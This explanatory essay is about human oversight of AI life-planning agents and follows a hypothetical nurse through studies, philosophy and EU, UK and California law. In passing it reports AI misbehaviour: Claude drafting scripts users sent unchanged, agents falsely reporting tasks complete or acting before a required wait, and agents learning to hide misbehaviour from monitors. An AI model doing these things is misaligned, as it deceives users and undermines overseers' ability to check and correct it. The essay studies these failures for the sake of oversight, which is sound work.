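They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit her job. Claude could distort her beliefs by misleading her about how well she suits other roles. It could distort her value judgements by leading her to put pay or a job title above the creative fulfilment she really cares about. It could also distort her actions by drafting a cover letter that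 doesn't reflect her real motives, which she then sends unchanged.

Researchers can rarely tell from a chat log what someone truly values, so they measured whether a conversation could lead to distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three forms of distortion. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" was mild, regularly handing over significant decisions was moderate, and outsourcing many decisions across several areas of life was severe.

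| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 245 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 70 | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | about 1 in 47 | about 1 in 113 | about 1 in 6,000 |

Actions were the most common form at the mild and moderate levels and the least common at the severe level. Many people handed over a decision or two, but very few did so with most of their decisions.

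The severe level for actions nearly describes automated life planning. If the nurse let a system run her work, housing and money, her case would probably be classed as severe even if the system served her perfectly. The figure of 1 in 6,000 therefore shows how rare such extensive delegation was in a chat assistant in 2025, but not how often it goes wrong.

The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion, compared with roughly 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. The rate for education and careers was also below 1% in Anthropic's chart, but this may not reflect the risk in conversations like the nurse's, because the category covered more than a third of all conversations and many of them were probably about homework or the wording of a CV.

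#### Scripts and second thoughts

Conversations most often risked distorting users' actions by providing complete scripts. In one group of severe cases, Claude wrote romantic messages for users, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending. These conversations ran to 50 or 100 exchanges or more. Users asked what to say, accepted the text with little or no change, and came back for the next instruction. Other users got scripts for job interviews or ending a relationship.

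Each of these users was in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because no message went out unless the user sent it. They could have rewritten every word but appear to have rarely done so.

The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations that a user had acted against their own values and regretted it, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and most of those users kept believing it. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, but they could recognise one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may not feel any.

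#### Conversations that users liked

Users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three forms.

When there were signs of actual distortion, ratings fell below average if users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, but stayed above average if they had adopted false beliefs. This is a serious problem for a user who oversees her own system, because her sense that a conversation went well is often the only test she applies. In these cases, she got no warning from it until she had acted, or got none at all.

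The researchers accept that, on a more generous reading, the ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and a person may be glad to let someone else decide. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

The more vulnerable the user was, the more often the conversation had the potential for distortion. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. The researchers counted major life transitions among the signs of vulnerability, and people are especially likely to consult a life planner during one.

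#### How far to trust the figures

The data come from one company's consumer product, and users of other assistants may behave differently. Two of the four authors work for that company, and its own models rated the conversations. The researchers compared those ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing.

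The study also looked at each conversation separately. If the nurse asked Claude to write her resignation letter and then spent an evening discussing it with her sister, the researchers would see only the request. They would also miss any regret she never mentioned to Claude. Their figures for actual distortion are therefore probably too low, and their figures for potential distortion include many people who came to no harm.

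In the rated sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in Claude, in its users or in who leaves ratings.

### How checking can wear out the checker

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They base their argument on other people's research, much of it about programmers, and report no experiment of their own.

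The most familiar problem Mitchell and colleagues raise is approval fatigue. When an agent keeps stopping for permission, its user gets used to pressing "yes" and gradually stops reading what she approves. They give no figure for how often users approve such requests. Even a very high rate would be hard to interpret, because most requests may deserve approval. Approving a lease as quickly as a restaurant booking would be stronger evidence of fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people take longer over complex requests.

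The user can also lose what psychologists call situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is going on around her. If the nurse had searched for a flat herself, she would know that she had rejected one because it was above a bar. When the system searches for her, she sees only an address and a price, so even if she has the right to refuse the flat, she knows much less about why she might want to.

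Users can also lose skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, although the operator still has to step in when something difficult happens. Danaher describes a small experiment that fits this, in which Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues gave people a logic puzzle about getting missionaries safely across a river. People who had on-screen hints solved it faster at first, but those without hints later solved it more efficiently and with fewer wrong moves, and remembered the solution better eight months afterwards.

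The nurse has compared pensions and flats before, so she has some skill to lose. Someone who starts using a planner at 18 may never acquire it. Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. But a user who is the only check on her own system needs to keep the skill of checking it.

Finally, Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals from tired users could affect the system itself. Developers often train and evaluate models using signs of user approval. If tired users approve a short, confident summary faster than one that includes doubts, training may make such confident summaries more common, even if no one intends it. These summaries in turn make it easier to approve without thinking.

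The evidence for this loop is incomplete. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and looked at which ones the model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgement. So the loop is not inevitable, but this preference model did little to prevent it.

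Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. That difference is real, but the user could adapt by giving the agent less to do.

### Danaher's defence of outsourcing

Danaher would probably find some of this too gloomy. He tests AI assistants against the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy. People must choose for reasons they can understand, have an adequate range of valuable options, and be free from coercion and manipulation.

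Nobody can properly consider 400 vacancies, so a good shortlist from an assistant may leave the nurse freer than the full list would. She can also have an understandable reason for accepting a recommendation without understanding the recommendation itself. If the system has been right about rents for three years, it is sensible to trust it about rents again. Danaher sees a serious problem only when deference becomes so automatic that the person no longer decides to defer.

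He finds manipulation harder to dismiss. Assistants can keep adjusting how they present choices as they learn what works on a particular person, and he accepts that users can't handle this alone. But he adds that people have never formed their preferences in isolation. For centuries the Church shaped the choices of ordinary Europeans, and in his view it was often more restrictive than today's technology companies.

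He also defends some scripted messages. If he asks an assistant on Monday to send his partner three affectionate texts during the week, he may mean every word. So may a shy person who asks Claude to help with an apology, but this is not true of the users who read their own messages and no longer recognised themselves.

Danaher makes a good case that outsourcing is compatible with autonomy, but oversight requires more than autonomy. Nobody would call him unfree for leaving his tax return to an accountant, but he might still miss a mistake in it. Likewise, the nurse could freely decide, for good reasons, to rely on her planner and still be unable to catch its mistakes.

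### An assistant that asks questions

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) proposes assistants that improve their users' judgement. Koralus starts with a dilemma. Without AI, people may be unable to cope with the number and difficulty of their choices and lose agency, the ability to act effectively. If AI steers their choices, they may lose autonomy and end up with what he calls "autocomplete for life".

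Koralus rejects the popular solution of having the AI nudge people towards good choices. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. People can discuss a nudge that everyone gets and object to it, but if a planner nudges each user differently, they have nothing in common to discuss. Koralus also worries that people who always accept a good default won't learn how to choose when circumstances change. For example, the default for the nurse's pension might suit someone who stays with one employer for life but not someone who moves.

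Koralus takes the philosophy tutor as his model. A good tutor makes sure that students have faced the main questions about their own views, without trying to convert them. Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it, by her own standards, after considering any of the relevant questions. In one example, a hungry man in a hurry orders from a restaurant because an app lists it as popular. He would have chosen differently if he had stopped to think, because he doesn't accept the fear of missing out as a reason.

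An assistant of this kind might ask the nurse whether she would still want to move if the new hospital also put her on nights. It could ask what she would do if her mother fell ill, or whether she has checked that she can make up the missed pension payments. If she still wanted to go, her approval would mean more. If a question changed her mind, Koralus would say the new view was her own, whoever raised the question, because she reached it by her own standards.

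The questions have to stop somewhere, and Koralus says that someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't need to ask whether another table has lovelier friends. He thinks the assistant should help people reach a stable judgement with as little effort as possible. He also wants users to own and control their assistants, with enough privacy to protect freedom of thought.

The main difficulty is that a planner can also steer the user through the questions it asks. A planner that earned a commission on the nurse's move could ask her about burnout every evening and never mention her mother. Koralus recognises the danger and says the assistant must itself be seeking the truth. But the nurse can't tell from a list of reasonable questions whether the assistant is doing that, or which questions are missing.

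Koralus reports no test of such an assistant. As an early sign that the idea could work, he cites an experiment in which conversations with an AI lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The experiment shows that an AI can change people's minds for the better, but not that questions alone would do so or would leave a person's judgement freer.

People may not want it either. The Claude users who asked for verdicts and scripts tended to like getting them. The nurse may not want to be taught at the end of a night shift.

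### Making approval harder

A more modest remedy is to add friction, meaning steps that slow the user down and make her think. Mitchell and colleagues collect many such designs. An agent might have the nurse write down what she would do before it shows her its plan, or ask her, before a major step, what evidence would change her mind. It might also have her confirm the pension rule before it pauses her payments.

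The evidence for friction is encouraging but limited. Thinking first has helped reviewers in other experiments, but Mitchell and colleagues adapted most of their designs from earlier research and did not test them on agents. Users may also find such systems annoying. A hospital can require its staff to use one anyway, but the nurse can switch to a planner that never asks her anything.

Friction also has to be selective, or it will cause the fatigue it is meant to cure. Suppose the system asks the user for approval 40 times a day and she spends 15 seconds on each request. That comes to 70 minutes a week, but she never has time to look anything up. If it asked her only about the five most important decisions of the week, she could spend 14 minutes on each, which might be long enough to find the relevant pension rule. But she would no longer see the small choices, such as which flats the system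 never shows her.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shared shifts, refresher training and a second reviewer for important actions. These remedies need an organisation to arrange them. A private user has no such organisation, and the EU's AI Act does not count her as a "deployer" with duties of her own.

The user can improvise some safeguards. She could plan one thing a month without the system to keep in practice, ask her sister to read the plan, or consult a rival system. In *AI for life strategy advice*, one person asked eight AI tools to improve the same life plans and scored the results from −5 to +5. Auren, a commercial product for life guidance, got −2. The scores are one person's opinion, but by comparing tools, that person at least saw advice that a single tool would not have given.

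Agreement between two planners would be weaker evidence than it looks. Koralus notes that models trained on the same data may behave very similarly, so both planners could make the same mistake about the nurse's pension. Calling the pension scheme would be a better check.

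## Setting the rules in advance and inspecting afterwards

If the nurse checks only the five biggest decisions of the week, the system makes all the small ones without her. It answers messages, turns down invitations and drops flats from the list. She could approve these too, but then she would be doing most of the planning herself.

She could also read a summary every month, but a summary can reveal a problem too late. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research-group head whose agent declines meetings for her. It has a good reason each time, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on the students she supervises. This would dismay her, because she cares about supervising them, but she couldn't see the pattern from any single refusal. She might see it in a weekly total if she thought to sort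 it by who had asked, but by then the students would have gone without her help.

Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, in which the person who delegates first writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must call in a human. After each period of work she inspects what the agent did and rewrites the agenda. She still reviews some actions as they happen, but the agenda determines which ones.

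Managers have long delegated in roughly this way, by setting goals and limits beforehand and judging results afterwards. But a manager can leave a lot unwritten, because a new colleague learns what matters from the people around her, and the manager can ask whether she understands why it matters. An AI agent doesn't learn from coworkers in this way, and talking to it may not change how it behaves later. Baum and colleagues therefore think people have to tell an agent explicitly what a colleague would have picked up on the job.

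### Meaningful human control

Someone who writes rules for a system and then goes to work may not still be in control of it. The best-developed account of when they would be in control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. Governments and researchers adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant.

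In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a philosophical definition of meaningful human control. They hold that a system is under such control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. They argue that a human's presence is not enough, since an operator may be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", and that control does not have to happen at the moment of action.

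A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that reliably told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A planner could likewise offer the nurse day posts because most 34-year-old nurses accept them. She might be delighted, but the planner would keep offering her day posts even if she came to prefer nights.

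The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and also sees that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. Control can fail when one person has the first kind of understanding and another has the second. The programmers of a weapon may know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the planning company's engineers might know that their system sometimes guesses at pension rules but consider the plan the nurse's responsibility, while the nurse might accept that responsibility but assume that the system looked up the rules.

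Even a system that meets both conditions can serve bad ends, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept.

### Proximal and distal reasons

A system may track some of a person's reasons and miss others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action, such as the intention to brake. Distal reasons are more complex and further from it, such as a plan to get home safely, a value, or a social norm. One movement can have several reasons. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to go home, and to get an early night so that she does well at work.

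In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The car was responsive to his proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car failed to detect the lorry and wasn't designed to halt safely if he stopped supervising it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore think that, although the pedals worked, the car was not under his meaningful control.

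A life plan depends mostly on distal reasons. The nurse wants regular hours so that she can see her friends. Her system could book each viewing for an hour when she is free, reply politely to every recruiter, and turn down birthday drinks because she has an early start. Each entry in her calendar would be correct, but after a year she might have regular hours and few friends left.

Distal reasons are also harder to settle. Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that a person's reasons, weighed against each other, may not favour any single option. If moving and staying are on a par in Chang's sense, the system can't determine which to choose by tracking the nurse's reasons, and it should hand the choice back to her.

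Researchers also disagree about which reasons count. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) argues that a system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really favour an action, whether or not they move the person. That makes sense for a weapon but is risky for a life planner, because a company could claim to know what the nurse has reason to want and overrule what she says she wants. Baum and colleagues accept Veluwenkamp's view but tie the reasons to a person's roles, as when a researcher must keep a manuscript confidential because she belongs to an institution. Roles would cover the nurse's duties to her patients or to a child, but not her wish to live by the sea, and it is hard to see who except her could be an authority on that wish.

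### Six rules for the nurse

Baum and colleagues expect an agenda to cover four things: the purposes of the delegation, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the triggers for calling a human. The nurse's agenda might read as follows.

1. Find me work without night shifts, and keep me out of debt. If you can't do both, tell me.
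2. You may search, compare, and book interviews and viewings. Don't sign, resign, pay or cancel anything in my name unless I have approved that exact step.
3. Keep me within an hour of my mother, because I am the one who goes when she falls. If you suggest anywhere further away, tell me in the first line and explain what makes up for it.
4. Treat a step as irreversible if I couldn't undo it within a month for less than £500. Before any such step, show me what I could lose and the best plan that avoids it.
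5. After I approve an irreversible step, wait seven days before you carry it out. I can cut the wait short, but not within a day of a night shift.
6. Phone my sister Ruth, and do nothing more until one of us answers, if I have been silent for five days, if I approve two irreversible steps in a week, or if you can't find a pension rule in the scheme's own documents.

Rule 3 includes its reason because Baum and colleagues want an agenda to contain reasons that other reasons can outweigh. In their example, the head of a research group lets her agent decline unsolicited press requests, but she would want it to make an exception for an old collaborator writing as a journalist. Nobody could list every such exception in advance. If the nurse's mother moves in with a son who can look after her, a system that was given the reason for the hour can check whether that reason still applies.

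Writing a rule doesn't make a system follow it. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to bind an agent: training it to respond to the agenda, building limits into its decision process, and placing controls outside it. Which of these the nurse can rely on depends on the rule. A simple timer can enforce the seven days, and her bank can refuse a payment without a code from her phone, but no control that simple can make the system give her mother's falls the right weight. It therefore seems wise to put her most important protections into rules that need no judgement from the system.

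### One proposal from beginning to end

Baum and colleagues divide the work into specification, runtime (when the agent acts) and inspection. They call the repeated cycle a spiral because each round should improve the agenda.

In the specification phase, the nurse writes her six rules and tests them on invented job offers before the system contacts anyone. During the test, the system counts a 50-minute drive as within an hour, though she has no car, so she adds "by public transport" to the rule.

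The system then starts work, and in April it finds the day post in the new city. It tells her in the first line of its proposal that the job is four hours from her mother. It also shows her a plan that avoids resigning, in which she asks her own hospital for a day post. She prefers the move and approves the resignation on a Thursday, which starts the seven-day wait. The offer expires the following Wednesday, so the system asks the new hospital for more time and gets until Friday.

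The plan pays for the nurse's move by pausing her pension contributions, but the system can't tell from the scheme's documents whether she could make them up later. It phones Ruth, who gets the nurse to ring the scheme, and the nurse learns that she couldn't. She can't afford to move without the pause, so on Monday she withdraws her approval, and the letter never goes out.

In May she and her adviser inspect the log. The system kept to all six rules, but when they sort its actions by person, they find it turned down 11 of 14 invitations from her friends, each because of a viewing, an interview or her need for sleep. She had no rule about friends because it hadn't occurred to her that she needed one. She adds a rule that protects two evenings a month. Baum and colleagues think much of the point of inspection is that it helps people discover commitments they had never put into words. It also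 turns up cases the rules left open and gives others affected, such as her friends, a chance to object.

Revising the rules is also risky because the system may have changed the person revising them. If the nurse relaxes rule 3 after two months of articles about burnout, the new rule may be her considered view or the result of the articles. She could keep dated copies of the agenda so that her adviser can see what changed and ask her why.

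### Four ways it can fail

In a *specification failure*, the person leaves out something that matters or states it badly. For example, the system followed the nurse's instructions, but she had not included a rule about friends.

A *translation failure* happens when the system fails to apply the agenda as the nurse meant it. Suppose it turns rule 3 into a filter that deletes every job more than 60 minutes away. She never hears about an excellent day post 65 minutes from her mother, although she had asked for an explanation in such cases, not a ban. The same failure occurs if she changes a rule in May and the system still uses the old one in June.

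In a *compliance failure*, the system has the rule in usable form but acts against it. For example, a recruiter writes that the offer closes tonight, and the system sends the resignation letter on the second day of the wait. Baum and colleagues cite tests of live agents in which Shapira and colleagues recorded eleven kinds of failure, including false reports that a task was complete. A nurse who trusted such a report might wrongly believe her pension payments had restarted.

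*Inspection failure* means that nobody properly compares the record with the agenda. The nurse may skip the May review because she is tired. The company can also cause it by giving her 10,000 log entries with no way to sort them by person.

Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet the requirements of their scheme. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and can't yet have it, people should postpone using them. Their paper is philosophical and doesn't test whether people can write and maintain such agendas. They warn that the work takes time and attention, and that a person without support will fail at it even if the software is sound. A nurse who bought a planner because she was too tired to plan is clearly at risk of this.

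### Who has to answer

Suppose an employment office runs the system and one of its officials writes the agenda. If the plan harms the nurse, Baum and colleagues hold him to what Maximilian Kiener, one of the four, calls strict moral answerability. This means he owes certain people an explanation if they ask for one, whether or not he is to blame. He might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or offer an excuse by admitting that the agenda had a gap but showing that he couldn't reasonably have known. If he can do neither, he may deserve blame.

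His answerability is "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault. Suppose he wrote a careful agenda and read the logs, but the system found the nurse a job on a ward that closed without warning three months later. If protecting her from such losses was part of his role, he still owes her an account.

The philosopher David Shoemaker would disagree. He holds that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody can respond to a harm they couldn't foresee. Kiener replies that the official had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, and writing the agenda was one of them. This reply is persuasive for familiar types of harm, such as losing a job, but it becomes weaker as the type gets broader, because almost any misfortune counts as "a plan turning out badly".

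The person who set the agenda is responsible for specifying it badly or inspecting the results carelessly. The provider is responsible if the system mistranslates the agenda or fails to comply with it, and if the logs are unreadable. Both can be fully responsible for the same harm, because on this view one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who should pay compensation.

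All this suits the employment office better than it suits a private subscriber. If the nurse writes her own agenda, she would mostly owe the explanation to herself, though her mother might also be entitled to one. The nurse can demand an explanation from the company, but it will probably begin by pointing to the agenda she wrote.

### Luck and the appearance of control

One objection concerns moral luck, where people's moral standing depends on things they don't control. Two officials might write the same agenda with the same gap. The first never meets a case the gap affects, while the second does, and his client loses her home. Under the scheme, the second official seems to be at fault because of bad luck. Baum and colleagues reply that both officials were answerable all along for what happened within their roles. They argue that luck affects only how good an answer each can give, and that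 an official has an excuse if he couldn't have foreseen the gap. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it. In practice, though, only the unlucky official is likely to face questions, and people may find it hard to remember how reasonable the agenda looked before the harm.

The other objection is that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. An office could produce both every month without changing anything the system does. Baum and colleagues accept that their scheme can't prevent this, but they think it makes a sham easier to recognise. A sham agenda is likely to be a flat checklist, without the reasons a real one contains. A real inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions. The official also remains answerable even if his paperwork is complete. These signs help only if somebody independent reads the documents.

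### A second AI that reads the logs

The nurse may never get through two months of log entries, but another AI could read them in minutes and send her a page of findings. It could report that the system had sent a letter early or turned down 11 invitations from friends, but she would have to say whether she minded.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some support to this idea. AI monitors can find misbehaviour in an agent's record that a hurried person would miss, and they often do better when they can read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But they also overlook some misbehaviour, and an agent trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to hide what the monitor looks for.

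*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a less formal example, in which Anthropic had Claude manage an office vending machine. Claude lost money in the first month, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. In the offices of the Wall Street Journal, however, Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and bought live fish. The second agent did not prevent these mistakes, and because Anthropic changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much it contributed to the better results elsewhere.

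The main limit on a second AI is that it may share the errors of the one it checks. Researchers have found that language models, even from different companies, tend to make the same mistakes more often than chance would explain. Suppose a planner gets a pension rule wrong in 20 of 1,000 plans. A second AI that overlooks one error in five would report 16 of them. A second AI that had learned the same wrong rule might overlook four in five and report only four. The official who received that report might well conclude that the planner had improved.

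A reader from another company might share fewer errors, but probably still some. Giving it the text of the pension scheme would help more, because it could then check the plan against the rule. The official could also pick ten entries at random each month and read them without the reader's help.

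## What the law counts as real human involvement

The law on automated decisions treats plans that an official never opens as solely automated, though he may learn a good deal about the planning system by reading ten log entries a month. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its guidance on AI that a person must intervene meaningfully in every decision for a system not to count as "solely automated".

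Two European laws deal with human checks of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data, and the AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems.

### A ban that a signature can avoid

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, regulators and the EU's highest court treat it as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

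There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Suppose an employment office's system stops the nurse's benefit because she turned down a job in its plan. Article 22 applies if nobody at the office had a part in the decision, but not if an official considered her case and then stopped the benefit. With an official involved, the office doesn't need to rely on an exception and owes her none of the safeguards that come with one, though the rest of the GDPR still applies. The office therefore has an obvious reason to have somebody sign the decision.

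European regulators warned in 2018 guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), repeats the guidelines' central requirement that oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

The person also has to be involved early enough. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM is automated decision-making) separates human involvement, which happens while an organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, a review that someone can ask for afterwards. Only involvement keeps a decision outside the rule. If the office let its system stop benefits and promised a human review to anyone who complained, it would still be making automated decisions.

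Article 22 also does not cover decisions with minor effects, which is a problem for life planning because most of a planner's choices are minor. Missing one flat hardly changes the nurse's life. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dealt with a similar difficulty in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), annexes to a letter about software that selects tax returns for extra checks. The authority considers the effect of one ordinary check too small to count, but it told the tax office to assess the effects together and to watch for any that repeat or reinforce themselves, for instance if the rules kept selecting chronically ill people with high care costs and low incomes. By the same reasoning, 397 hidden vacancies might count even if one would not, though the authority was writing about tax.

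### When the score is the decision

The company that makes the planner might say that it decides nothing, because it only supplies plans and the office acts on them. SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, used this argument before the Court of Justice of the EU in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her score, it told her the number and outlined how scoring works, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

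The Court rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. Otherwise the lender could point to an employee who had signed the refusal, while SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not owe the woman the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. A Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, notes that the ruling applies even when a human makes the final decision.

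Human review still matters under the judgment. If an official studies the nurse's file and forms his own view, the result no longer depends mainly on the score. His review before signing matters more than his signature. But the Court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much. It did not need to settle cases where people follow a score, say, two times in three, because the German court that referred the case said a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

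### What "meaningful" asks of a reviewer

The Dutch authority published its draft guidance in March 2025 and the final version that July. Several commenters on the draft asked about its legal status, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final version, presents the guidance as practical help for organisations, so the guidance explains the law without adding to it. The guidance doesn't settle what counts as a "decision" or when an effect is significant.

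The draft goes into most detail about what a reviewer has to know. He should have the skill to make the decision himself, a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, and the ability to consider facts the algorithm lacks. In one example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had been to the dentist.

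This could be hard to achieve with a planner that runs on a language model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*, the Dutch authority concludes in another draft, on the right to an explanation, that nobody can at present adequately explain the results of opaque models such as large neural networks. If specialists cannot explain these models, an official is unlikely to understand how one produced a plan. He could still usefully check the plan against the pension rules, but that might fall short of what the authority asks for.

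The draft sets no minimum time, because some decisions need more thought than others, but it warns that daily targets may leave too little. In the August letter, the authority went further and said that time pressure or a confusing system could make a decision "solely automated" in law even though an employee took part. An adviser with 80 plans to read in a day could therefore fail to count as involved in any of them.

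Authority means that a reviewer may overrule the system and does so when necessary. The draft describes Polish public employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer also warned them not to correct the profiles, saying the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overruled the algorithm, although the rules allowed it.

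Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied these ideas in its letter to the tax office. The office had more than 100 tools for selecting taxpayers and reported human involvement for over three-quarters of them. The authority did not accept this as sufficient. It told the office to find out whether the involvement was meaningful, and to change its training or working methods where it was not.

#### Britain's red, amber and green

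British legislation now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The definition is part of Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The solicitor Erskine-Fox (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Act replaces a general prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards. British organisations can therefore automate more decisions openly and have less need to pretend that a human took them.

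In March 2026, the regulator, the ICO, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new articles, and *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment. In the report, the ICO considered whether someone can really influence a decision before it applies and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Most of the employers it studied believed that their software only supported decisions, but the ICO found that many decisions were solely automated in practice.

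The regulator's example is a manager whose screen marks applicants red, amber or green. He was trained to review every score, but he reads the green applications properly and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated. The same vacancy can therefore involve a human decision to hire one applicant and an automated decision to reject another. In a survey that the report cites, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals had fully automated the rejection of applicants.

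The ICO also says that designing a scoring model or choosing its settings does not count as real human involvement on its own, because people do this work long before any decision about a particular person. So under the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues propose, even careful rules that an official writes into the agenda would not by themselves take the nurse's plan outside the British provisions.

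#### California

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about work, housing, education, health care and lending, but only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a human to decide, but the agency dropped that provision. California's rules are narrower than SCHUFA, under which a score can count as an automated decision even if a human makes the final one.

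| | Knowledge | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines | Competent to decide; considers all relevant data | Not specified | Can change the decision |
| Dutch guidance | Understands broadly how the results arise; can consider facts the algorithm lacks | Enough for the decision at hand | Can overrule the system, and does so when necessary |
| UK regulator | Competent to alter the decision | No fixed minimum, but a glance is too little | Has discretion to change the result before it applies |
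| California | Can interpret the output; analyses it with other relevant information | Not specified | Can change the decision on the basis of that analysis |

These requirements resemble three of the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight: understanding, power and, where regulators mention workload, self-control. They address motive less, although the Dutch draft warns against instructing reviewers to favour the organisation. None of the four sets a minimum share of errors a reviewer must catch. An official could meet every requirement in the table and still overlook the gap in the nurse's pension, as many of the radiologists overlooked wrong ratings.

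### The overseer in the AI Act

An organisation can avoid the rule in Article 22 by involving a human. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruiting workers, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and judging whether people qualify for essential public benefits.

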